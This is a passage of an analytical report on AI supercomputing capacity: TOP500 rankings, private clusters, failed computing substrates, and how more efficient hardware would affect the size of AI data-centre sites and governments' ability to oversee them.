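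Mixed-precision results allow a fairer comparison of LineShine and Colossus 2. LineShine reaches about 7.9 exaflops on the HPL-MxP benchmark, where Frontier reaches 79 percent of its 16-bit peak. If Colossus 2 reached the same share of its own 16-bit peak, it would run at about 870 exaflops, or 110 times LineShine's speed. That is optimistic for a site of many buildings, but even at a tenth of that speed, Colossus 2 would be about 11 times as fast as LineShine.

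### Why most AI clusters are missing from the TOP500

A private machine would probably lead the TOP500 if companies entered their largest ones. Eagle's 8-bit peak implies that it has about 14,500 H100s, which averaged 39 teraflops each on Linpack. At that rate, the 200,000 chips in Colossus would reach 7.7 exaflops, three and a half times LineShine's score. Larger machines usually lose some speed per chip, but Colossus could lose two-thirds of its speed and still rank first. So precision alone doesn't explain why the largest AI clusters are missing from the list.

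Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and companies gain little from it. Pilz and colleagues note that a Linpack run takes machines and engineers away from more profitable work. But the machine time costs little compared with the hardware. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list a problem size of 37.6 million equations for LineShine, which implies a run of about four and a half hours. If xAI spread the $7 billion cost of Colossus over five years, that much time would cost about $700,000, or one ten-thousandth of the price. Preparation would cost more, but a company that wanted the publicity could easily afford it. Microsoft, for example, entered Eagle.

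Commercial secrecy probably matters more. Companies announce some clusters in promotional blog posts but stay vague about the number and size of their clusters so that competitors learn less. Linpack results also give them little to advertise, because customers who want to train or use AI don't need to solve equations in 64-bit precision, and newer AI chips offer proportionally less 64-bit speed.

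Other machines are missing from the list for political reasons. According to Pilz and colleagues, Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions. LineShine's entry in 2026 was an exception. Xinhua reported that China had only 18 systems on the November list, compared with 163 for the United States. The United States thus had a third of the listed machines but, in Pilz and colleagues' data, about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance.

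The list leaves out much of the world's computing capacity. All 500 listed machines together reach 19.57 exaflops on Linpack, which about half a million H100s would match at Eagle's per-chip rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI chips amount to more than 15 million H100 equivalents, as reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The 30-fold difference is only a rough guide because H100 equivalents measure low-precision speed, not the high-precision speed that Linpack tests.

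### Are AI data centers taking the hardware?

Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. At that pace, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. The ten fastest machines kept their places, and the combined speed of the list grew by 4.4 percent in six months. By contrast, 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the amount of AI computing added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

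The list's organizers concluded that growth had moved to "AI factories" (large data centers for AI), and from capability systems, which are built to run one enormous problem, to capacity systems, which serve many smaller jobs. Shilov (2026) made a stronger claim in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, with a headline about AI data centers that "soak up new hardware".

The organizers are clearly right about where new computing goes. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But AI companies can take most of a fast-growing supply without reducing what laboratories buy. AI caused the low turnover only if its buyers raised prices or lengthened waiting times enough that other institutions postponed purchases. Higher prices for graphics chips make that plausible, but the count of new machines is not enough to confirm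 it.

Turnover on the Top500 list had also been falling since about 2012, well before the AI boom, as owners kept their computers longer. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) called the November 2025 list the weakest for new machines since the publication began this analysis in June 2024. Missing entries from China and from companies also lower the count of new machines, even if laboratories buy as many as before.

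Laboratories can still get AI chips. The highest-ranked newcomer in November 2026, at number 12, was a South Korean government machine with Nvidia's GH200 chips and a Linpack speed of 343 petaflops. AI demand therefore probably contributed to the record low, adding to a decline that began for other reasons.

### The Energy Department's partnerships

The US Energy Department has responded to the private boom by sharing machines with the companies that supply them. Traditionally, it specified a computer, invited bids and paid the winner in installments. Under terms described by a department official in October 2025, chip makers and cloud companies supply the new machines and the capital, the department provides the sites, and both sides use the computers. The following month, the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use the supercomputers of national laboratories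 and private companies for AI and science.

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the first machine from the US Department of Energy's partnerships with chip companies to reach the TOP500. It entered the November 2026 list at number 14, with AMD processors and MI355X accelerators, and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The partners planned to deliver the other, Discovery, in 2028. For Argonne, the department announced Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000, both in partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle.

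Even Solstice would be much smaller than the leading private sites. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's data, so Solstice would have about 250,000 H100 equivalents, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 already has. It would still be a large increase for the department, with nearly six times El Capitan's 16-bit peak. The partnerships also make it harder to classify machines as public or private. Pilz and colleagues put jointly owned systems in a separate category, along with private projects that get more than a quarter of their money from a government.

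## Does the record predict what AI developers would do with new hardware?

The argument that the largest AI sites would stay large after a change of substrate has four premises:

1. Buyers of leading machines always wanted more computing than they had.
2. They kept spending when hardware improved.
3. They could buy new substrates in large quantities.
4. AI developers resemble those buyers.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion follows only if spending grows enough. At constant spending, a substrate that improves performance per watt more than performance per dollar reduces power draw, as transistors did in the IBM 7090. AI developers might therefore have to spend more to keep their sites as large as before.

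### Demand and spending

The best evidence that leading buyers wanted more computing is that Livermore kept expanding BlueGene/L after it had become the world's fastest computer, and that Oak Ridge made each new leading supercomputer 8 to 10 times as fast as the last.

But a history of record-holders leaves out laboratories that were content with the computers they had. Demand also depended on having an urgent use for the machine. SAGE's forerunner, Whirlwind, nearly lost its funding before the Soviet bomb test, and in 1997 the Energy Department's laboratories were ordering larger machines while using only 59 percent of the capacity they already had. The record therefore shows that leading buyers wanted more computing when they had a pressing problem and someone willing to pay, not that they always wanted more.

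The evidence on spending is similar. Buyers seldom cut their spending when hardware improved, but there is little sign that they raised it because of the improvement. After transistors arrived, Los Alamos paid almost four times the price of a 709 for Stretch, and the real price of a leading machine rose 14-fold from the Cray-1 to Frontier. But the ASCI program grew because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons, and Oak Ridge spent about as much on Summit as on Jaguar, even though Summit was 59 times as efficient.

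### Substrates that failed to take over

Tubes, transistors and microchips dominate the history of computing because they succeeded. Judging the prospects of a new computing technology from these three alone would be survivorship bias, since other technologies attracted talented engineers and public money but never replaced silicon.

One was gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that allows faster circuits than silicon. It changes a microchip's material but keeps the same basic kind of switch, so it was a smaller step than a new substrate. Seymour Cray, who designed the Cray-1, chose it for the Cray-3 because he did not want to join the trend toward many slower processors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*. He aimed for ten times the speed of the Cray-2. The museum's catalog entry, *Cray-3 CPU section*, notes that Cray had to invest in the company that made the chips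 and that the machine was difficult to manufacture.

Livermore ordered the first Cray-3 for $30 million but canceled the order in 1991, after Cray's company missed a deadline for intermediate tests. It instead bought a C-90, a silicon machine at a comparable price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*. Cray's company did get the Cray-3 working and lent one to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), where it drew 90 kilowatts, less than half as much as a Cray-2. According to NCAR's *CCC Cray-3*, the company built four prototypes and was working on four more that it hoped to sell. It found no buyers and filed for bankruptcy in March 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) blamed technical and financial trouble, made worse by a fall in government funding for supercomputers after the Cold War. The Cray-3 is therefore also a counterexample to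 the premises about demand and spending.

Superconducting computers have failed more often. Superconductors carry current without resistance at very low temperatures, and most superconducting computers are designed around Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors. A junction can switch in a few trillionths of a second. According to Physics Today's *Between research and development*, General Electric and most of its competitors had already given up on an earlier superconducting switch, the cryotron, after seeing that silicon chips worked at room temperature and suited mass production. IBM worked on a Josephson computer from 1972 to 1983, and a Japanese government program continued through the 1980s, but neither produced a full computer.

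American agencies tried again in 1996 with the Hybrid Technology Multi-Threaded project, or HTMT. The design had 4,096 superconducting processors running at about 50 GHz, with optical links to memory at room temperature. Sterling and Bergman (1999), in *A Design Analysis of a Hybrid Technology Multithreaded Architecture*, thought a petaflop might be feasible within five to seven years. Thomas Sterling had earlier helped build Beowulf, a cheap cluster of ordinary processors, so he was not committed to exotic hardware.

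The HTMT project ended in 2000. *On the Road Towards Superconductor Computers* (Dorojevets, Strukov and colleagues, 2004) explains that the most complex superconducting chips of the time had a few thousand junctions, while HTMT's processors needed several million each. Sponsors were reluctant to commit several hundred million dollars before anyone had demonstrated even a small superconducting microprocessor. Engineers then built one with about 63,000 junctions. The first version made so many errors that they could not finish testing it, and by 2004 they had shown only that parts of the second version worked. Planners had thought silicon machines could not reach a petaflop before 2010, but Roadrunner did so in 2008.

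In 2012 the advisory group JASON assessed the technology for the National Security Agency. The table gives estimates from *Superconducting Computing* (Eardley, Garwin and colleagues, 2012). An attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule.

| Task | Silicon, attojoules | Superconductor, without cooling | Superconductor, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one switch | 100 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Operate one logic gate | 200 | 0.4 | 120 |
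| Move one bit 1 millimeter | 100,000 | Under 1,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory | 5,000,000 | 160 | 50,000 |

Commercial refrigerators used about 300 watts to remove one watt of heat at these temperatures, so the thousandfold advantage of superconducting circuits in switching energy shrank to about threefold. They kept a large advantage in moving data, which uses much of a supercomputer's energy. But their memory cells were far larger than ordinary ones, and a supercomputer needs very many of them. Eardley and colleagues advised against building a petaflop superconducting processor. They doubted that the technology would beat silicon in speed or energy within a decade, and it did not.

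These failures make any particular new substrate less likely to reach AI data centers. Developers who can't get a new substrate in quantity will keep buying silicon, so the failures don't make the largest sites more likely to shrink. A substrate available only in small quantities might still matter for oversight, since it could give a small site unusually high computing power.

### Optical and superconducting hardware in 2026

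Optical computers are closer to use in AI data centers than superconducting ones. The British company Lumai represents numbers as the intensity of light and does arithmetic by passing the light through lenses and other components. ARIA, a British public research agency, plans to test Lumai's servers in a commercial data center, according to a company announcement on Photonics Online, *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. Lumai expects the servers to use as much as 90 percent less power and to reduce the total cost of ownership to about a tenth.

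Those figures apply to running AI models, not training them, and Lumai's hardware does only part of that job. It handles prefill, in which the model processes a user's prompt, while silicon chips still handle decoding, in which the model produces its answer. Lumai says this combination cuts energy use by a factor of 16 or more. If decoding uses as much energy as before, a 16-fold cut is possible only if prefill used at least 15/16, or about 94 percent, of the original energy, even if the optical hardware uses none. That may be true of some tasks with long prompts and short answers, but it cannot be true of all tasks.

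The German company Q.ANT also combines optics with silicon. In November 2026 it demonstrated a language model running on a graphics chip and an optical processor that computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies. Q.ANT plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027, according to the announcement, Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. For now, optical hardware is more like the graphics chips that Oak Ridge added to Titan than the transistors that replaced tubes, because it speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest on the old hardware.

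Superconducting AI hardware is at an earlier stage. In December 2026 the American company Great Sky and the Belgian research center imec agreed to develop proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting circuits with ordinary silicon, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*. Great Sky has made several test chips, but large-scale production is still a goal.

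### How AI developers differ from government laboratories

| | Government laboratories | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of a leading machine | About $600 million (Frontier) | About $7 billion (Colossus) |
| Source of money | Yearly appropriations | Revenue and investors |
| Pace of purchases | A new machine every three to six years at Oak Ridge | Sites expand in stages, often within months |
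| Cost of falling behind | Delayed research and lost prestige | Lost customers and investors |
| Main work | Scientific simulations | Training, experiments and serving users |

The differences in money and rivalry suggest that the government record underpredicts AI's growth. A cloud company can rent out additional computing power, whereas a government laboratory earns no revenue from it. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's cloud revenue had grown 48 percent in a year, and Google's had more than doubled.

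Spending has grown to match. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, though not all of it on AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. That total is almost three times what Fitzgerald's figures imply for 2024, an increase of about 70 percent a year, while the real price of leading government machines grew by 6 percent a year.

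Meta expects to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but it does not plan to reduce its computing as a result. The improvements may include software as well as hardware. In the same quarter, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. It described the efficiency gain as a way to make Muse profitable once revenue has grown. This is only a plan, but it fits the rebound pattern.

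The supply of electricity is one of three other differences that could make the record overpredict growth. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if its power draw kept doubling every year. That is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site draws so much. They expected permits, equipment shortages and local opposition to make power the main limit on growth. No government laboratory came close to such a limit. So far, though, the largest sites have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues forecast.

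A shortage of electricity would stop sites from growing but would not make them shrink. A developer that can't get more power has a strong reason to buy efficient hardware and fill the available capacity with it. Lumai's chief executive, Xianxin Guo, argues that power already limits AI more than demand does, although his company has a commercial interest in efficient hardware.

Investors could also withdraw. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. Amazon's was negative $42 billion. After the October results, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had the worst trading day in its history and Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent, but Microsoft's rose. Alphabet's investors were also worried about slow growth in its search business, so AI spending was not the only reason for its fall.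 Even if investors withdrew, it would be difficult to stop spending suddenly. Google, for example, had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September.

The least certain difference is how much more computing customers will want. If new hardware cut the price of computing by two-thirds, customers would have to use three times as much to keep total spending level. Companies turn away business today, which suggests that they could sell considerably more, but this is weaker evidence of how much customers would want if supply grew tenfold or a hundredfold.

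AI work is also easier to spread among sites than the table suggests. AI developers resemble government laboratories in their appetite for computing, but they have less need to put it all in one machine. A company can serve users from many places, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained across several supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to encourage this practice. AI computing could therefore keep growing quickly even if the largest single site did not.

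### The access effect and the performance effect

A new substrate would help small developers as well as large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the consequences with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of computing b, and that computing produces an AI model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

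The function f_h represents the price-performance of hardware, and f_a represents the efficiency of training algorithms. Improving either raises the performance that a given investment buys.

This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment produces a better AI model, so the developers who spend the most can build models with abilities that no earlier model had.

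Suppose one developer can spend $1 billion on training and another $100 million, and some ability costs $2 billion to reach. Hardware with three times the performance per dollar would cut that cost to about $670 million, which only the large developer could afford. After another sevenfold fall in price, the small developer could reach the ability too, but by then the large one would probably have moved on to other abilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these abilities later spread.

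Pilz, Heim and Brown assume at first that everyone gets the improvement at the same time. If a large developer instead bought the whole early supply of a new substrate, its lead would grow and others would get access later. A performance ceiling would shrink the lead. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing no longer gives anyone much of an advantage there. But where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can be very profitable. This gives the largest developers an incentive to keep buying hardware, and a laboratory simulating the climate has no such incentive.

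### A substrate with ten times the efficiency

Suppose a new substrate delivers 10 times the performance per watt and 3 times the performance per dollar. The starting point is Colossus, with about 300 megawatts of power and $7 billion of hardware.

| Choice | Computing | Hardware spending | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computing | × 1 | $2.3 billion (× 0.33) | 30 megawatts (× 0.1) |
| Same spending | × 3 | $7 billion (× 1) | 90 megawatts (× 0.3) |
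| Same power | × 10 | $23 billion (× 3.3) | 300 megawatts (× 1) |

At constant spending, power falls to 3/10 of its old level. To return to that level, spending has to grow by a factor of 10/3, or 3.3. If spending grows by a factor of g each year, this takes

years = log(10/3) / log(g)

Leading AI supercomputers have had g = 1.9, so the recovery would take 1.9 years. At the 6 percent annual growth of government machines, it would take about 21 years. The answer therefore depends much more on how fast developers raise their spending than on the observation that past buyers wanted more.

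After returning to its old power draw, the site would still be below its old trend. After 1.9 years, the same growth in spending would bring it back to 300 megawatts with the new substrate, compared with about 1,000 megawatts without it. If nothing else changed, the site would continue to draw 30 percent of the power it would have drawn without the substrate.

The developer could also keep the site at 300 megawatts and get ten times the computing immediately, but it would need $23 billion at once. Filling a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $78 billion. Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion in all of 2026, so the largest companies could afford one such site, though perhaps not several. Both costs could be wrong by a factor of three because the estimate for Colossus is so uncertain.

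The calculation assumes that the developer can buy as much of the new hardware as it wants, replaces all its old hardware at once and can run its existing programs on the new machines. It also assumes that performance per watt and per dollar improve at the same rate afterward, which is close to what Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers. It leaves out the cost of electricity. At $1 million per megawatt-year, using 210 fewer megawatts would save about $1 billion in five years, enough to buy only 15 percent more hardware.

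Some of these assumptions exaggerate the fall in power. A developer with enough electricity would probably keep its old chips running alongside the new ones. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centers 7 to 40 years, so it would have a reason to fill its existing buildings long after the first new hardware arrived.

The most important assumption is that the whole computer becomes ten times as efficient. AI chips account for only about half of the power used by the equipment in an AI supercomputer. If the chips became ten times as efficient but memory, networks and everything else stayed the same, the whole computer would be only 1.8 times as efficient. If performance per dollar also tripled, the same spending would buy a computer that draws two-thirds more power instead of less. New hardware that makes computing much cheaper but only slightly more efficient would therefore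 make the largest sites bigger even without a larger budget.

### Overseeing AI by the size of its sites

In all three cases in the table, the site would still draw more than 10 megawatts, the level above which Koopmanschap and Barten judged most sites detectable. Inspectors could probably still find the leading developers, but they would have more trouble working out how much computing a site contained. If they used the old ratio of computing to power, they would underestimate the site's computing tenfold.

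If a developer kept spending constant, satellite images might show a new site with less cooling equipment than the old one, even though it did three times the computing. If the developer kept power constant, the images might show no change, because the new hardware could use the same building, power lines and cooling towers while computing rose tenfold. A treaty that limited the megawatts at each site would allow that increase unless the parties revised the limit.

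Someone who wants only as much computing as today's largest systems provide poses the greater danger to oversight. With the new substrate, the equivalent of Colossus would need 30 megawatts, which its owner could split among three 10-megawatt sites. The hardware would still cost $2.3 billion, so a government or a large company could try this more easily than a small group could. Ordinary progress in chips would eventually have the same effect, but a new substrate would give regulators less time to adapt.

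Some AI hardware is already moving into smaller sites. New data centers take so long to build that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled equipment for running AI models in existing telecommunications and shared data centers, according to *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026). Such buildings would look ordinary from above because they predate the AI hardware.

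Regulators could rely less on buildings and more on information about the hardware. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. The total matters more if developers divide training among sites. Governments could also track production of the new devices. Early supply would probably come from a few factories, much as Cray depended on one company for his gallium-arsenide chips. This would work only if the rules covered the new devices, and rules written for today's chips might not.

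Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks for a time, because dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in their AI models. Before smaller developers catch up, governments could test those models, share warnings and prepare defenses. New hardware that quickly became available to everyone would give governments less time to do this. If an ability gave attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, watching the largest sites would no longer be enough, and governments might have to restrict access to the hardware or the AI models.
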